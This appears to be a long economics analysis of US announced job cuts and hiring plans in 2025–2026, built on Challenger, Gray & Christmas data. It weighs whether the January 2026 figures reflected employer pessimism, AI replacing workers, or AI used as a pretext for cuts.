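| 2019 | 74,040 | 650,524 | 1,207,751 |
| 2020 | 23,229 | 1,185,058 | 3,190,862 |
| 2021 | 72,063 | 991,832 | 1,752,417 |
| 2022 | 77,630 | 617,394 | 1,482,364 |
| 2023 | 32,764 | 625,555 | 780,123 |
| 2024 | 5,376 | 670,636 | 769,953 |
| 2025 | 6,089 | 400,451 | 507,647 |
| 2026 | 5,306 | | |

January hiring plans fell by more than four-fifths between 2023 and 2024 and then barely changed for two years, so whatever caused the drop happened well before 2026.

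Hiring plans in January 2026 were the lowest for any January on record, but employers announced fewer planned hires in December 2023, in May and July 2024, and in June, July and August 2025. Four weeks before the record low, the headline of Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) reported the highest December hiring since 2022. Employers announced 15,802 planned hires in December and January combined, 12% more than in the same two months a year earlier.

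### How a few announcements set the figure

According to JOLTS, US employers hired a little over 5 million people a month in 2025. January's planned hires equal about 0.1% of that. The count of planned hires depends on large companies that are opening a site or recruiting for a busy season.

In April 2025, insurers accounted for 12,000 of the 16,191 planned hires. Nearly all of those jobs were probably at the car insurer Progressive, because PropertyCasualty360's *Progressive plans to hire 12000 employees in 2025* (2025) reported that month that the company would hire more than 12,000 people. One announcement half that size in January 2026 would have raised the month's hiring plans from a record low to the highest January total since 2023.

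Some planned hires are not new jobs. Those counted in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Federal Cuts Dominate March 2025 Total* (2025) include 3,972 federal workers whose layoffs the government had rescinded. They made up 30% of the month's planned hires, and the firm did not know whether all of them had gone back to work.

The firm also misread its own series in that report. Hiring plans rose 46% in the first quarter of 2025, to 53,867, from the 36,795 listed in the firm's table for the first quarter of 2024. The firm reported a 16% fall because it used 64,163, the monthly average for all of 2024, as the year-earlier figure.

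Holiday recruitment makes up most of the hiring plans that employers announce each year. Employers announced 79% of the planned hires for 2025 in September and October, and 87% of those for 2024. The monthly total rose from 1,494 in August 2025, the lowest in the series, to 117,313 in September. Retailers, mostly recruiting for the holidays, accounted for 96,450 of the September plans, CME Group reported.

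The 34% fall in hiring plans in 2025 came entirely from those two months. In the other ten months, plans rose by 8%, from 99,317 to 107,196.

Even the size of the autumn fall depended on when companies announced their plans. At the end of September, planned hires for the year were 58% lower than in 2024, according to *Report US employers announced 54k job cuts in September* (2025), an article from the New Jersey business association NJBIA. Employers announced another 283,138 hires in October, which narrowed the gap to 35%, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025).

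### Who planned to hire in January

Insurers planned 2,500 hires in January, 47% of the total. Makers of industrial goods planned 779, energy companies 430, consumer-products companies 415 and government employers 400. Seventeen of the 30 industries, including retail, finance and technology, planned none.

In January 2025, technology companies planned 2,780 hires, the most of any industry, and carmakers planned 1,800. In January 2026, carmakers planned 18. The declines in these two industries were much larger than the fall in the overall total, and the insurance jobs offset more than half of them.

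The zero for technology is a poor guide to whether software companies still needed people, because Challenger counts Amazon as a technology company. Technology companies accounted for 258,599 planned hires in 2025, more than half of the national total, and most of those jobs were probably temporary ones handling Amazon's holiday orders.

The firm did not name the insurer behind the 2,500 jobs. The most likely candidate is the car insurer GEICO, which opened a second building in Richardson, Texas, on 15 January and said it had announced 2,500 new jobs in the area since December 2024. GEICO announced only 1,000 of those jobs that day and planned to add them over two years (GEICO, 2026). It had announced another 500 in December 2024 and more than 1,000 in March 2025.

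If Challenger recorded the full 2,500, its count included about 1,500 jobs from earlier announcements. Without them, the January hiring total would have been about 3,800, and the record would have been set by a much wider margin. The identification is based on a matching number and month, so it could be wrong.

Insurance accounted for nearly half of the country's announced hiring plans, but the industry was losing jobs. KPMG's *January 2026 jobs report* (2026), the accounting firm's review of the government's payroll figures, lists finance among the sectors with the largest private-sector job losses that month, with insurance carriers accounting for much of the decline.

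### How hiring plans recovered during 2026

Planned hires rose to 12,755 in February and 32,826 in March, according to CME Group (2026). Employers recruiting for the spring holidays (8,071), aerospace and defence companies (5,450) and government (4,203) accounted for more than half of the March total. Planned hires fell back to 10,049 in April. The total for the first four months was 60,936, still 13% below the same period of 2025.

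In May employers announced 19,536 planned hires, just enough to put the year ahead of 2025. That was about twice the 9,683 announced in May 2025. CME Group (2026) described the May figure as 361% higher than a year earlier, but that is the increase from May 2024, when employers announced 4,236.

In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026), Andy Challenger said that hiring was up 25% over the previous year, and concluded that AI was shifting the labour market without dismantling it. A 25% rise on the 86,132 hires planned in the first seven months of 2025 is only about 21,500 jobs, far too few to support that conclusion, though he may be right about AI. A month later, in the firm's *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026), he was more cautious and said he would like to see more hiring alongside the low layoffs.

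Blumenfeld reported that hiring plans through November were 36% higher than in the same months of 2025, when they totaled 497,151. The increase is about 179,000 planned hires.

Most of the lead came in the autumn. According to the headline of Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August Challenger Report* (2026), hiring plans were 37% above the previous year's. That appears to compare the first eight months of each year. If so, the lead at the end of August was only about 32,000, and employers must have added the other 147,000 or so between September and November, when holiday recruitment dominates the count. Bramwell (2026), in *U.S. Companies Announce Fewest October Job Cuts in Three Years*, likewise linked October's pickup in hiring plans to the holiday shopping season.

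The 100,000 seasonal jobs at UPS may account for more than half of the year's increase in hiring plans. Challenger counted 353 planned hires in the entire transportation industry in 2025, although delivery companies take on extra staff every winter. If Challenger counted the UPS jobs in 2026, hiring plans rose by only about 16% without them, and part of the total increase reflects UPS announcing a number that was missing from the 2025 count.

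### Low hiring and low firing

Hiring was weak by 2025, though the Challenger series greatly exaggerates the decline. Planned hires outside September and October fell by 88% between 2022 and 2025, while JOLTS hires fell by less than a fifth, from more than 6 million a month to a little over 5 million.

Layoffs stayed low too, and economists called the combination a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market. In late 2025, S&P Global (2025) quoted one of them, Shawn DuBravac, on why it might last. He said companies would rather hold their payrolls steady than risk having to rehire later. An employer unsure about the coming year can keep its staff and leave vacancies unfilled.

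The 1.2 million job cuts announced in 2025 are fewer than the layoffs and discharges that JOLTS records in a single ordinary month, so the total is less at odds with this than it seems. CME Group (2026) still used the phrase a year later to describe October 2026, when employers announced only 43,994 cuts.

Unemployment can rise when hiring slows, even if layoffs don't increase. People also become unemployed when they quit or start looking for a first job, and many stay unemployed until somebody hires them. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1% of people with jobs become unemployed each month and 24% of the unemployed find work. Ignoring people who enter or leave the labour force, the unemployment rate settles at 1/(1 + 24), or 4%, where as many people become unemployed each month as find work. If the share finding work falls to 19% and nothing else changes, the rate rises to 1/(1 +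 19), or 5%, and the average search lengthens from about four months to more than five.

The number of jobs can fall in the same way. Roughly 5 million people leave their employers each month, and about as many start new jobs. If employers hire 2% fewer people while departures hold steady, employment ends up 100,000 lower than it would have been, without any announced layoffs. November 2026 fell 96,000 jobs short of the forecasts that Scripps News reported, and slightly slower hiring could by itself produce a gap that large.

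Weak hiring mainly hurts people who need a new employer, including young people seeking their first jobs in AI-exposed occupations. Marketplace's *Jobs data has see-sawed lately. What can we expect for October?* (2026) reported that by November 2026, openings outside health care and manufacturing were weak, and many workers were long-term unemployed or stuck in jobs they disliked. Wage growth was also slowing, as one would expect when workers have fewer outside offers to bargain with.

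Yet the unemployment rate was only 4% that month. Low hiring does not always raise unemployment, partly because workers who see few openings are less likely to quit, so employers have fewer departures to replace.

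## The case that employers expected a weak economy

Andy Challenger argued in the Challenger, Gray & Christmas report that the high total of job cuts announced in January meant employers had made most of the plans late in 2025 and were "less-than-optimistic about the outlook for 2026". Several news outlets repeated the remark.

### From a January total to a forecast

The argument implicitly relies on the timing of company budgets. Large companies usually set their budgets in the autumn, and those that expect weak sales budget for fewer staff. If they announce the cuts in January, that month's total partly reflects what they expected a few weeks earlier for the year ahead.

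Challenger was probably right about the timing. UPS had been giving up Amazon's parcels since early 2025, and Amazon was finishing a reduction it had begun in October. Companies also dislike announcing job cuts during the holidays, as he told the trade publication Supply Chain Dive, so some plans made in the autumn aren't announced until the new year. That delay happens every winter, so it doesn't explain the increase from January 2025. Employers announced 143,988 cuts in December and January combined, over 60% more than in the same two months a year earlier.

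The holiday delay also makes the low December total, which Challenger had called "a positive sign", less encouraging. He told Supply Chain Dive that he "wouldn't read too much into it" because it was only one month, and the same caution applies to January.

The motive is harder to establish. An employer that decides in November to cut jobs in January may expect a recession, or it may have too many managers or want a higher profit margin. "The outlook for 2026" could also mean a company's own prospects, which may be poor even in a growing economy.

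The firm listed 28,392 of the cuts under market and economic conditions, which gives some support to the idea that employers expected a weak economy. But about half of those may come from a miscount at Trinity Health, and the category includes employers struggling with current conditions as well as those expecting worse.

### Openings, payrolls and claims

Harrison and Cooper (2026) pointed out in *U.S. Macro Weekly* that most of the other labour-market figures published that week were also weaker than forecasters expected. Job openings fell by 386,000 in December to 6.54 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). Wallace (2026) reported for CNN in *The job market was already 'slim pickings'* that this was the lowest level since September 2020.

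Openings are the best of these indicators for Challenger's purpose because they reflect what employers intend to do. Elizabeth Renter, an economist at the personal finance company NerdWallet, thought the December fall could indicate uncertainty about the new year. The largest declines were in professional and business services (257,000), retail (195,000) and finance and insurance (120,000), so the weakness extended well beyond the industries behind the January job cuts. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, calculated that unemployed people outnumbered openings by almost 1 million, the widest gap since 2017 apart from the pandemic.

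Employers were advertising fewer jobs, but they were not dismissing more people. Layoffs and discharges were little changed at 1.8 million in December, as were hires at 5.3 million. Smith (2026) reported in *THINK Ahead* that James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, suspected the official figures exaggerated the fall in openings, because Indeed's data had been steadier. ZipRecruiter's *January Job Openings Rise, But Trend Unlikely to Hold* (2026) later reported that openings recovered to 6.9 million in January.

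The payroll company ADP (2026) estimated that private employers added only 22,000 jobs in January. Education and health services added 74,000, so all other private employers together lost 52,000. Workplaces with 500 or more employees lost 18,000 jobs, while medium-sized ones gained 41,000. The losses at large workplaces fit the Challenger count, which consists mostly of announcements by large companies. The gains in education and health services fit less well with the surge in health care cuts, since health employers as a group were evidently still hiring.

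Initial claims for unemployment benefits rose to 231,000 in the last week of January, above the 212,000 that economists had forecast. Mutikani (2026), writing for Reuters, attributed much of the rise to snowstorms and problems with seasonal adjustment, which makes it weaker evidence of increasing layoffs than it first appeared.

Heavy snow and freezing weather had closed workplaces across much of the country, leaving some people temporarily out of work. Before seasonal adjustment, claims rose by 5,301 in Pennsylvania, 3,421 in New York and 2,214 in New Jersey. Batten, in *U.S. Initial Unemployment Claims Surged in Latest Week*, also thought the storm could have raised the figure. Claims fell only to 227,000 the following week, according to Bloomberg's *US Jobless Claims Settle Back After Severe Winter Weather* (2026), so the weather probably did not explain the whole increase.

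Shops and delivery companies normally dismiss many temporary workers in January, so government statisticians adjust the number of unemployment claims downwards. Employers had hired fewer holiday workers than usual in late 2025, so they had fewer to dismiss. The usual adjustment was then too large and made claims look unusually low for most of January. Claims rose when this effect wore off, and would have risen even if employers were dismissing no more people than before. Samuel Tombs of the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics had told CNN earlier that week that weak holiday hiring explained the low January claims.

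The four-week average of jobless claims was only 212,250. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics told Reuters he saw no sign of the layoffs he would expect early in a recession.

Neither side could learn much about the January announcements from these unemployment claims, because few of the people affected could have applied for benefits by 31 January. Amazon had a 90-day transfer period, and UPS was relying on attrition and buyouts. The number of workers who received layoff notices reflects employers' plans more closely, and CBS News reported an estimate by the data company Revelio Labs that it rose 64% from December to January. But December is usually quiet, so that comparison has the same weakness as the 205% jump in announced cuts.

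### The pressures employers named

Tariffs were financial executives' top concern for the fourth quarter in a row, closely followed by demand, sales and revenue, in a survey of more than 500 companies described in the Richmond Fed's *CFO Outlook for 2026* (2025). In a February survey by the Conference Board, a business research group, 71% of chief executives said tariffs had raised their costs. Some 44% had passed those costs on to customers or intended to, and 27% had absorbed them, according to Georgia CEO's *CEO Confidence Rose Significantly in Q1* (2026).

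A company that absorbs a tariff has to accept a lower profit or save money elsewhere, perhaps by cutting staff. Challenger, Gray & Christmas might then list those cuts under cost-cutting or restructuring, so its tariff total could leave out some cuts that tariffs caused.

Consumer demand was uneven. In December, the share of small-business owners reporting lower sales over the previous three months was 8 percentage points larger than the share reporting higher sales, according to the NFIB, a lobby group for small firms (NFIB, 2026). Of the owners whose profits had fallen, 41% blamed weaker sales. Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said in a speech on 23 February that retailers had told him richer customers were still spending freely while others were buying less or choosing cheaper goods (Waller, 2026, *Labor market data*).

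Borrowing costs seem to have mattered less. Small firms paid an average of 8.4% on short-term loans in December, but only 3% of owners named financing and interest rates as their biggest problem.

Hospitals faced a different problem because they depend heavily on Medicaid and Medicare payments. Smith also noted that the surge in health care job cuts coincided with the expiry of provisions of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Their expiry sharply raised premiums, and patients who give up their insurance may leave hospitals with unpaid bills. These pressures come from government policy and could force a hospital to cut jobs even in a strong economy.

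### What executives expected

Several surveys asked business leaders about the year ahead. The Business Roundtable's *CEO Economic Outlook Index* (2025) covers 164 chief executives, mostly of large companies. The organisation calculates its indices by subtracting the percentage who expect a decrease from the percentage who expect an increase, then adding 50, so a reading above 50 means more executives expect an increase than a decrease.

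| Survey | Date | Economy or sales | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richmond Fed, financial executives | 11 Nov–1 Dec 2025 | 1.9% economic growth expected; 13.6% chance of contraction | Own workforce to grow 2.4% in 2026 |
| Business Roundtable, chief executives | 21 Nov–5 Dec 2025 | Sales index 120 | Hiring index 41 |
| Conference Board, chief executives | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 24% expected improvement, 38% a worse economy | 32% planned to add staff, 29% to cut |
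| NFIB, small firms | December 2025 | Optimists about business conditions ahead by 24 points | Net 17% planned to create jobs |
| Conference Board, chief executives | 3–16 Feb 2026 | 43% expected improvement, 13% a worse economy | 31% planned to add staff, 27% to cut |

In the Conference Board's survey from late 2025, more chief executives expected the economy to worsen than to improve. This is the best evidence for Challenger's view, because he says employers were deciding on the cuts they announced in January at about that time.

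By February, the share of chief executives expecting a worse economy had fallen by 25 percentage points, but the share planning to cut staff had fallen by only two. The share planning to add staff had also fallen slightly. If gloomy forecasts had been the main reason for job cuts, far more companies would probably have dropped their plans when the forecasts improved. This is an imperfect test, because companies do not rewrite their budgets every time the outlook changes, but it counts against Challenger's explanation.

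The Business Roundtable found the same split in a single survey. Chief executives expecting higher sales outnumbered those expecting lower sales by 70 percentage points, yet more chief executives planned to shrink their workforce than to expand it. Axios' *CEO sentiment improves despite gloomy hiring outlook* (2025) put the share planning reductions at 35%, up from 21% a year earlier. The survey doesn't ask executives to adjust for inflation, as Axios pointed out, so some of the expected sales growth may have come from higher prices. Even so, many large companies evidently thought they could sell more with fewer employees.

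Surveys of financial executives were mixed. AICPA and CIMA's *Economic Optimism Edges Down and Company Outlook Improves* (2025) found that the share of executives who were optimistic about the US economy fell from 34% to 28% in the fourth quarter, while the share optimistic about their own company rose from 37% to 41%. Fortune's *CFO confidence rebounds* (2025) reported that the consulting firm Deloitte found chief financial officers more confident about the economy and capital markets than at any time since late 2021.

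Small firms were mildly optimistic. According to NAM's *NFIB Small Business Optimism Edges Higher in December*, the NFIB optimism index was 99.5 in December, above its long-run average of 98, though the balance of owners expecting better conditions was 23 points lower than at the start of 2025. Small firms matter less here because they seldom announce job cuts.

Employers were more uncertain than pessimistic. HR Dive reported that in a January survey by the Conference Board, 43% of US chief executives ranked uncertainty as the biggest economic threat of 2026. In the Richmond Fed's survey, 17% of companies were laying off workers or leaving positions unfilled, and their most common reason was uncertainty about demand.

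Employers tend to respond to uncertainty by postponing hiring rather than dismissing people, so uncertainty explains the weak hiring of early 2026 better than it explains the job cuts.

### The objection from UPS and Amazon

The companies behind the two largest announcements, which made up 42% of the total, had reasons to cut jobs even without expecting a weak economy. UPS was giving up low-margin parcels from one customer, and Amazon was removing layers of management while its business boomed.

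Some companies may keep low-margin work and surplus managers when they expect rapid growth and cut both when they don't, which could support Challenger's view. But if we assume that all companies behave this way, almost any job cut becomes a sign of pessimism, and the January total adds no evidence beyond that assumption.

The other cuts don't clearly point to a weak economy either. Without UPS and Amazon, health care accounts for all of the remaining increase, and hospitals' problems were largely about public payments. Dow fits the argument better because its industry was in a long slump. The firm listed a combined 30,858 cuts under economic conditions, falling demand and tariffs, or about 16,900 if it did miscount Trinity's. Some closings and restructurings would also belong there, but the published reasons don't show which.

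The economist Mohamed El-Erian called the January figures "sobering" because employers were cutting jobs while output grew at about 4% a year. This suggested to him that employment was separating from economic growth, according to *The job market is off to a rocky start this year* (2026). Growth in the last quarter of 2025 was later reported at only 1.4%, held down by the government shutdown. Andrew Stettner of the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, told CBS News that the cuts were concerning but not a sign of wider economic trouble.

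### Disagreement at the Federal Reserve

Federal Reserve officials disagreed about how much danger the labour market was in, but several thought the economy was growing well. On 28 January Jerome Powell, the chair, said the outlook had "clearly improved" since December, according to the Associated Press's *Jerome Powell says economy has clearly improved since December* (2026). The Fed left interest rates unchanged that day.

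Waller voted for a rate cut instead. In *Statement by Governor Christopher J. Waller* (2026), he said he had heard in several meetings about layoffs planned for 2026, which he took as a sign of "considerable doubt about future employment growth". This supports Challenger on the timing, but Waller's argument is more careful. He thought employers doubted they would need more workers, but he described growth in economic activity as solid.

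Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, voted to leave interest rates unchanged but called the labour market fragile. In *Outlook for the economy and monetary policy* (Bowman, 2026), she cited the rise in job-cut announcements and that week's news from "two large employers", almost certainly UPS and Amazon. She feared that layoffs could rise quickly if economic activity weakened, although she expected the economy to keep growing. Her speech adds little independent support for Challenger's view, because she relied partly on the same announcements.

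Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, contradicted Challenger most directly. According to investingLive's *Fed's Daly* (2026), she wrote the day after his report came out that businesses were "cautiously optimistic" and growth was good, but that workers feared a sudden turn to "no-hiring, more-firing". She still called the situation precarious.

Outside economists were cautious too. Smith, at ING, called the January job cuts "a tad ominous" and thought the Fed might be complacent. Thomas Ryan of Capital Economics said the fall in openings might worry officials, but he would not conclude from it that the job market had worsened again, Saphir reported for Reuters.

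By 23 February the government had published an unexpectedly strong estimate of January job growth. Waller welcomed it but was not yet convinced, partly because ADP's estimate and the Challenger count, which he called "less scientific", suggested weakness. He put the odds that the improvement would last at close to even.

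## The case that AI was already replacing workers

At the start of 2026, many large companies expected to sell more with fewer employees. AI might explain this better than a weak economy does, if it was letting companies get more work out of each person. On this view, the January cuts were an early sign of a change that would continue even in a growing economy, and AI was behind more than the 7,624 cuts that employers attributed to it.

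### Who held this view

In late February 2026, Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, announced that it would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000. He said that business was strong and that Block was cutting jobs because a much smaller team using AI tools could do more.

The leaders of AI companies mostly made predictions. In January, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, repeated his warning that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In February, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, said that AI would automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months. Both predictions could turn out to be right even if AI had not replaced many people by January. Andy Jassy's warning about job losses at Amazon was also about the years ahead.

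The economist Mohamed El-Erian came close to the view that AI was already replacing workers when he suggested that employment was becoming less tied to economic growth. But output per worker can rise for many reasons besides AI.

In the autumn of 2025, Andy Challenger compared the moment to 2003, when "a disruptive technology" was also changing the landscape, Fortune (2025) reported. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) for March, he said that technology companies were replacing roles because AI could do some of their coding. He thought companies in other industries were still testing what AI could do. It couldn't completely replace jobs there, but it was causing job losses.

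### How AI can reduce jobs

The last part of that remark sounds contradictory, but AI can cost people their jobs without doing their work.

Montefiore eliminated 12 nursing jobs after adopting software from Datavant. The nurses worked in utilization review, checking whether patients' care was necessary and whether insurers should cover it. If their union is right that AI now does this work, AI replaced them directly.

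Automating a task doesn't always eliminate a job, though. Andy Challenger told Human Resources Director about a large company that had built an AI system to answer employees' questions about its handbook and benefits. The company's personnel staff used the time they saved to talk longer with people about their careers.

AI can also raise the output of people who keep their jobs. If ten programmers each become 25% more productive, eight of them can do the work that ten did before. Their employer could then dismiss two, or keep all ten if it has a use for 25% more software. Dorsey gave this kind of explanation for the cuts at Block. Such cuts also count as replacement, because AI makes up for the output of the people who left, even though nobody can point to a program that took over a particular person's job.

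Some employers cut jobs because they expect AI to save work later. Visa's 7% reduction seems to be an example, and the cuts that Procter & Gamble announced in November 2026 extend to 2030. Such a cut becomes replacement only if the technology eventually does the work. Otherwise, the remaining employees must work harder, or the company must hire again or leave some work undone.

Finally, a company may cut its payroll to pay for AI. Some technology companies say they are doing this, according to CBS News (2026), and Autodesk and Pinterest described their January cuts in similar terms. Andy Challenger said in April that even if AI was not replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles", Blumenfeld reported. People who lose their jobs this way can fairly blame AI, but it has not replaced them, just as a new factory does not replace salespeople who were dismissed to pay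 for it.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas groups all job cuts that an employer clearly connects with AI under one heading, whether or not AI now does the work. So the AI total would include many jobs that AI had not taken over, even if every employer told the truth.

### Why 7,624 could be too low

People who think AI was already replacing workers can reply that the heading also leaves out a great deal, because employers often have reasons to avoid mentioning AI. Blumenfeld reported in July that the new contract for nurses at Montefiore would require the hospital to meet union leaders if it was replacing workers with AI. The hospital disputed the union's account without making clear what the software was, so the 12 jobs are not in the AI total. The hospital may have been right, but agreeing with the union could have obliged it to hold such a meeting.

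Andy Challenger said in the same report that naming AI as a reason for job cuts can please investors but drive away employees and job applicants. He thought companies had swung from hedging about AI to "aggressively citing it", and he expected new regulations to make them cautious again. If he is right about the swing, January's figure probably left out more AI-related cuts than the figures for the following months did, and part of the later increase came from companies becoming more willing to cite AI.

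Other AI-related cuts may appear under restructuring. Digit.fyi (2026), a British technology news site, described the restructuring plans at Amazon, Citigroup and the telecoms company BT as built around automation and AI. Adding every January cut listed under restructuring, closings and cost-cutting to the 7,624 listed under AI gives an upper limit of 44,238, or 41% of the month's cuts. That is far too high to be realistic, since shops and factories close for many ordinary reasons, but a total well above 7,624 cannot be ruled out from the published categories.

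In May, Andy Challenger also linked some of the cuts from mergers and bankruptcies to AI. Employers had attributed 11,989 cuts to mergers and acquisitions in the first five months of the year, more than six times the total for the same months of 2025. According to Blumenfeld, Challenger took this increase and a jump in bankruptcy cuts to mean that companies were repositioning for "an AI-driven economy". The report included no evidence for the connection, and merging companies have long cut duplicate jobs.

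CME Group points out that the count can also miss jobs that an employer cuts in small batches over a long period. An employer that gradually needs fewer customer-service staff may never announce job cuts.

The best argument for a higher figure is that AI may have reduced hiring, which doesn't show up in announced job cuts. A company that used to recruit 50 graduates a year and now recruits 20 has eliminated 30 openings without announcing any cuts. In autumn 2025, Andy Challenger said AI was making it difficult for entry-level engineers in particular to find jobs, according to PYMNTS's *Cost Increases and AI Contribute to ‘Stagnating Labor Market’*. US employers hired about 5.3 million people in December 2025. If AI had reduced that hiring by 1%, about 53,000 fewer people would have been hired that month, seven times the number of job cuts attributed to AI in January.

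The 1% is only an illustration, and a count of announced job cuts cannot show whether the real figure was higher, lower or zero. The firm's data on hiring plans do not settle the question either. Andy Challenger said in July that demand for workers was showing up in aerospace, energy and manufacturing, in "work that happens on a floor rather than a screen", as one would expect if AI were taking over office work. But Blumenfeld reported that technology companies had announced 17,231 planned hires by then, more than any other industry. They had also announced nearly nine times as many cuts.

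### AI-attributed cuts after January

The number of cuts listed under AI rose fivefold between January and May, fell almost to zero by October, and jumped again in November.

| Month in 2026 | All announced cuts | Listed under AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | 7,624 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | 4,680 | 10% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
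| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% |
| September | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Most of these figures come from the firm's monthly reports. The AI figures for October and November, and the total for the year so far, come from International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026), which took them from the firm. The September figures are the totals minus the other months.

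The total of 142,393 was 160% higher than in the same months of 2025. It was also about two-thirds of the 214,218 cuts that the firm had listed under AI since 2023, a figure reported in CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. (The running total in the firm's March report, 107,094, was too high by exactly 7,624. The firm had apparently counted January twice, and its later totals do not have the error.)

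#### The rise in the spring

AI was the leading reason for job cuts in every month from March to July. It also accounted for about 70% of the increase in all announced cuts between February and May. People who had seen the January figure as the start of a larger trend could reasonably feel vindicated.

A few technology companies had a large effect on these figures. Block's reduction of more than 4,000 would account for most of the 4,680 cuts in February if the firm listed it under AI. Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, and the software company Atlassian also announced large cuts that they linked to AI, according to CFi.CN.

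The computer maker Dell was probably the largest contributor to the job cuts attributed to AI in March. Challenger, Gray & Christmas said that a reduction at Dell made up most of the technology industry's 18,720 cuts that month, which implies more than 9,360 jobs. Only two reasons, AI and closings, had totals large enough to include that many, and AI is much more likely. If Dell's cuts were counted under AI, the March total for AI would have been below 6,000 without them, and closings would have been the leading reason.

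The firm took the Dell figure from the company's annual filing. Such filings mainly describe the year that has just ended, so many of these jobs may have disappeared before March, and some before January. If AI was the cause, this would support the argument that it was already affecting employment when the January total came out. But it would also mean that the sudden rise in March partly reflects when Dell published its filing.

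The increase in May was broader. Technology companies announced 38,242 cuts, their most since August 2024, and financial technology companies announced another 5,731, most of them attributed to AI. Even so, Andy Challenger said AI was not yet "the jobpocalypse some predicted" and compared it with spreadsheets and email, which had made workers more productive.

#### The fall and the November jump

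In August AI dropped to fourth among the reasons cited for job cuts, behind restructuring, economic conditions and closings, and by October the monthly total attributed to AI was 97% lower than in May. This drop is hard to explain if the count measures how many workers AI replaced, since AI systems did not get worse over the summer and companies did not stop using them.

A fair reply is that companies announce cuts in bursts. A company that dismisses a fifth of its staff in April doesn't need to do so again in September, even though the software is still doing the work. The technology industry's cuts for all reasons also fell sharply, to 6,103 in August, so the AI figure largely rose and fell with one industry. On this reading, the year's total is more informative than any single month, and the 7,624 cuts in January are very weak evidence of how much work AI was doing at the time.

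In July, Andy Challenger still regarded AI-related cuts as limited outside technology. The exceptions tended to be single companies. In April he had said AI was the main reason cited for cuts in the chemical industry, but Dow accounted for about 4,500 of the industry's 4,975 cuts.

He changed his assessment after the November count, when he said AI was "back in a big way". Now "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies" were citing it. He said these employers were connecting AI and automation to long-term plans for how they would get work done, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), a repost of an article from The Hill.

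The figures support him on this point. Technology companies announced only 6,949 cuts in November. Even if all of them were attributed to AI, 14,043 of the month's AI-attributed cuts, or two-thirds, would have come from other industries.

The cuts attributed to AI in November may have come almost entirely from two companies. Andy Challenger singled out Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate for tying sizable cuts to AI, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). Procter & Gamble probably accounts for most of the 15,790 cuts in Ohio. Allstate, which is based in Illinois, could account for most of the 5,711 cuts by insurers, the most Challenger's firm has ever recorded for that industry in one month. The Ohio and insurance cuts total 21,501, slightly more than all the cuts attributed to AI in November. The firm has not published figures for either company,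 so this is an estimate of how large their cuts could be.

The two companies' plans also differ from what happened at Block. Procter & Gamble planned to make its product-supply cuts through automation, CFi.CN reported. Product supply includes factories and distribution, where automation often means conveyor belts and robots that need little or no AI. If the plan involves about 15,000 jobs, that is roughly 300 a month over four years. Allstate planned to cut staff as part of projects to raise efficiency with AI. Both companies expected AI or other machines to do the work, but people probably still held most of these jobs in November.

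Procter & Gamble had also been cutting jobs before it became an example of AI's spread. Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed most of the 10,057 consumer-products cuts in August to Procter & Gamble and the cosmetics company Estée Lauder. The firm listed only 3,462 cuts under AI that month across all industries, so it must have listed most of the consumer-products cuts under other reasons. The companies either had different reasons in August or explained similar decisions differently.

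The same uncertainty affects the whole series, because it records what employers say. A fivefold rise between January and May could mean that AI was taking over five times as much work, or that employers linked five times as many cuts to AI, including some they would have made anyway. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director in October that the labour data did not show AI replacing workers in large numbers.

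Economists at Goldman Sachs agreed that a wave of AI layoffs had not yet arrived. In their 2027 outlook, described in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026), they expected low hiring and low firing to continue through that year and AI to displace more workers afterward. If they are right, people who saw AI replacing workers in the January figures were wrong mainly about the timing.

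## The case that AI was a convenient explanation

In the Challenger, Gray & Christmas report on January's job cuts, Andy Challenger said it was "difficult to say how big an impact AI is having on layoffs". He said that executives were talking about AI, that many companies wanted to use it, and that the stock market "appears to be rewarding companies that mention it". If he was right about the market, companies had a reason to mention AI whether or not it contributed to their job cuts.

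Economists told CBS News that companies could be using AI as a pretext for job cuts. Andrew Stettner doubted that companies were cutting jobs "because they know AI can replace workers", but he thought they were investing in AI. Such companies may be cutting jobs to help pay for that investment, as Autodesk and Pinterest implied.

Sceptics call it AI washing when a company cites AI as the reason for a decision it made mainly for other reasons. According to Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?*, the term originally referred to companies that claimed to use AI when they didn't.

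### Why a company might blame AI

When a company cuts jobs because it hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, lost a big customer or faces higher costs, the real reason reflects badly on its managers or its prospects. If it says instead that AI now lets it do the same work with fewer people, the cuts look like progress. Outsiders can rarely check this claim, because they can't see how much work the software does.

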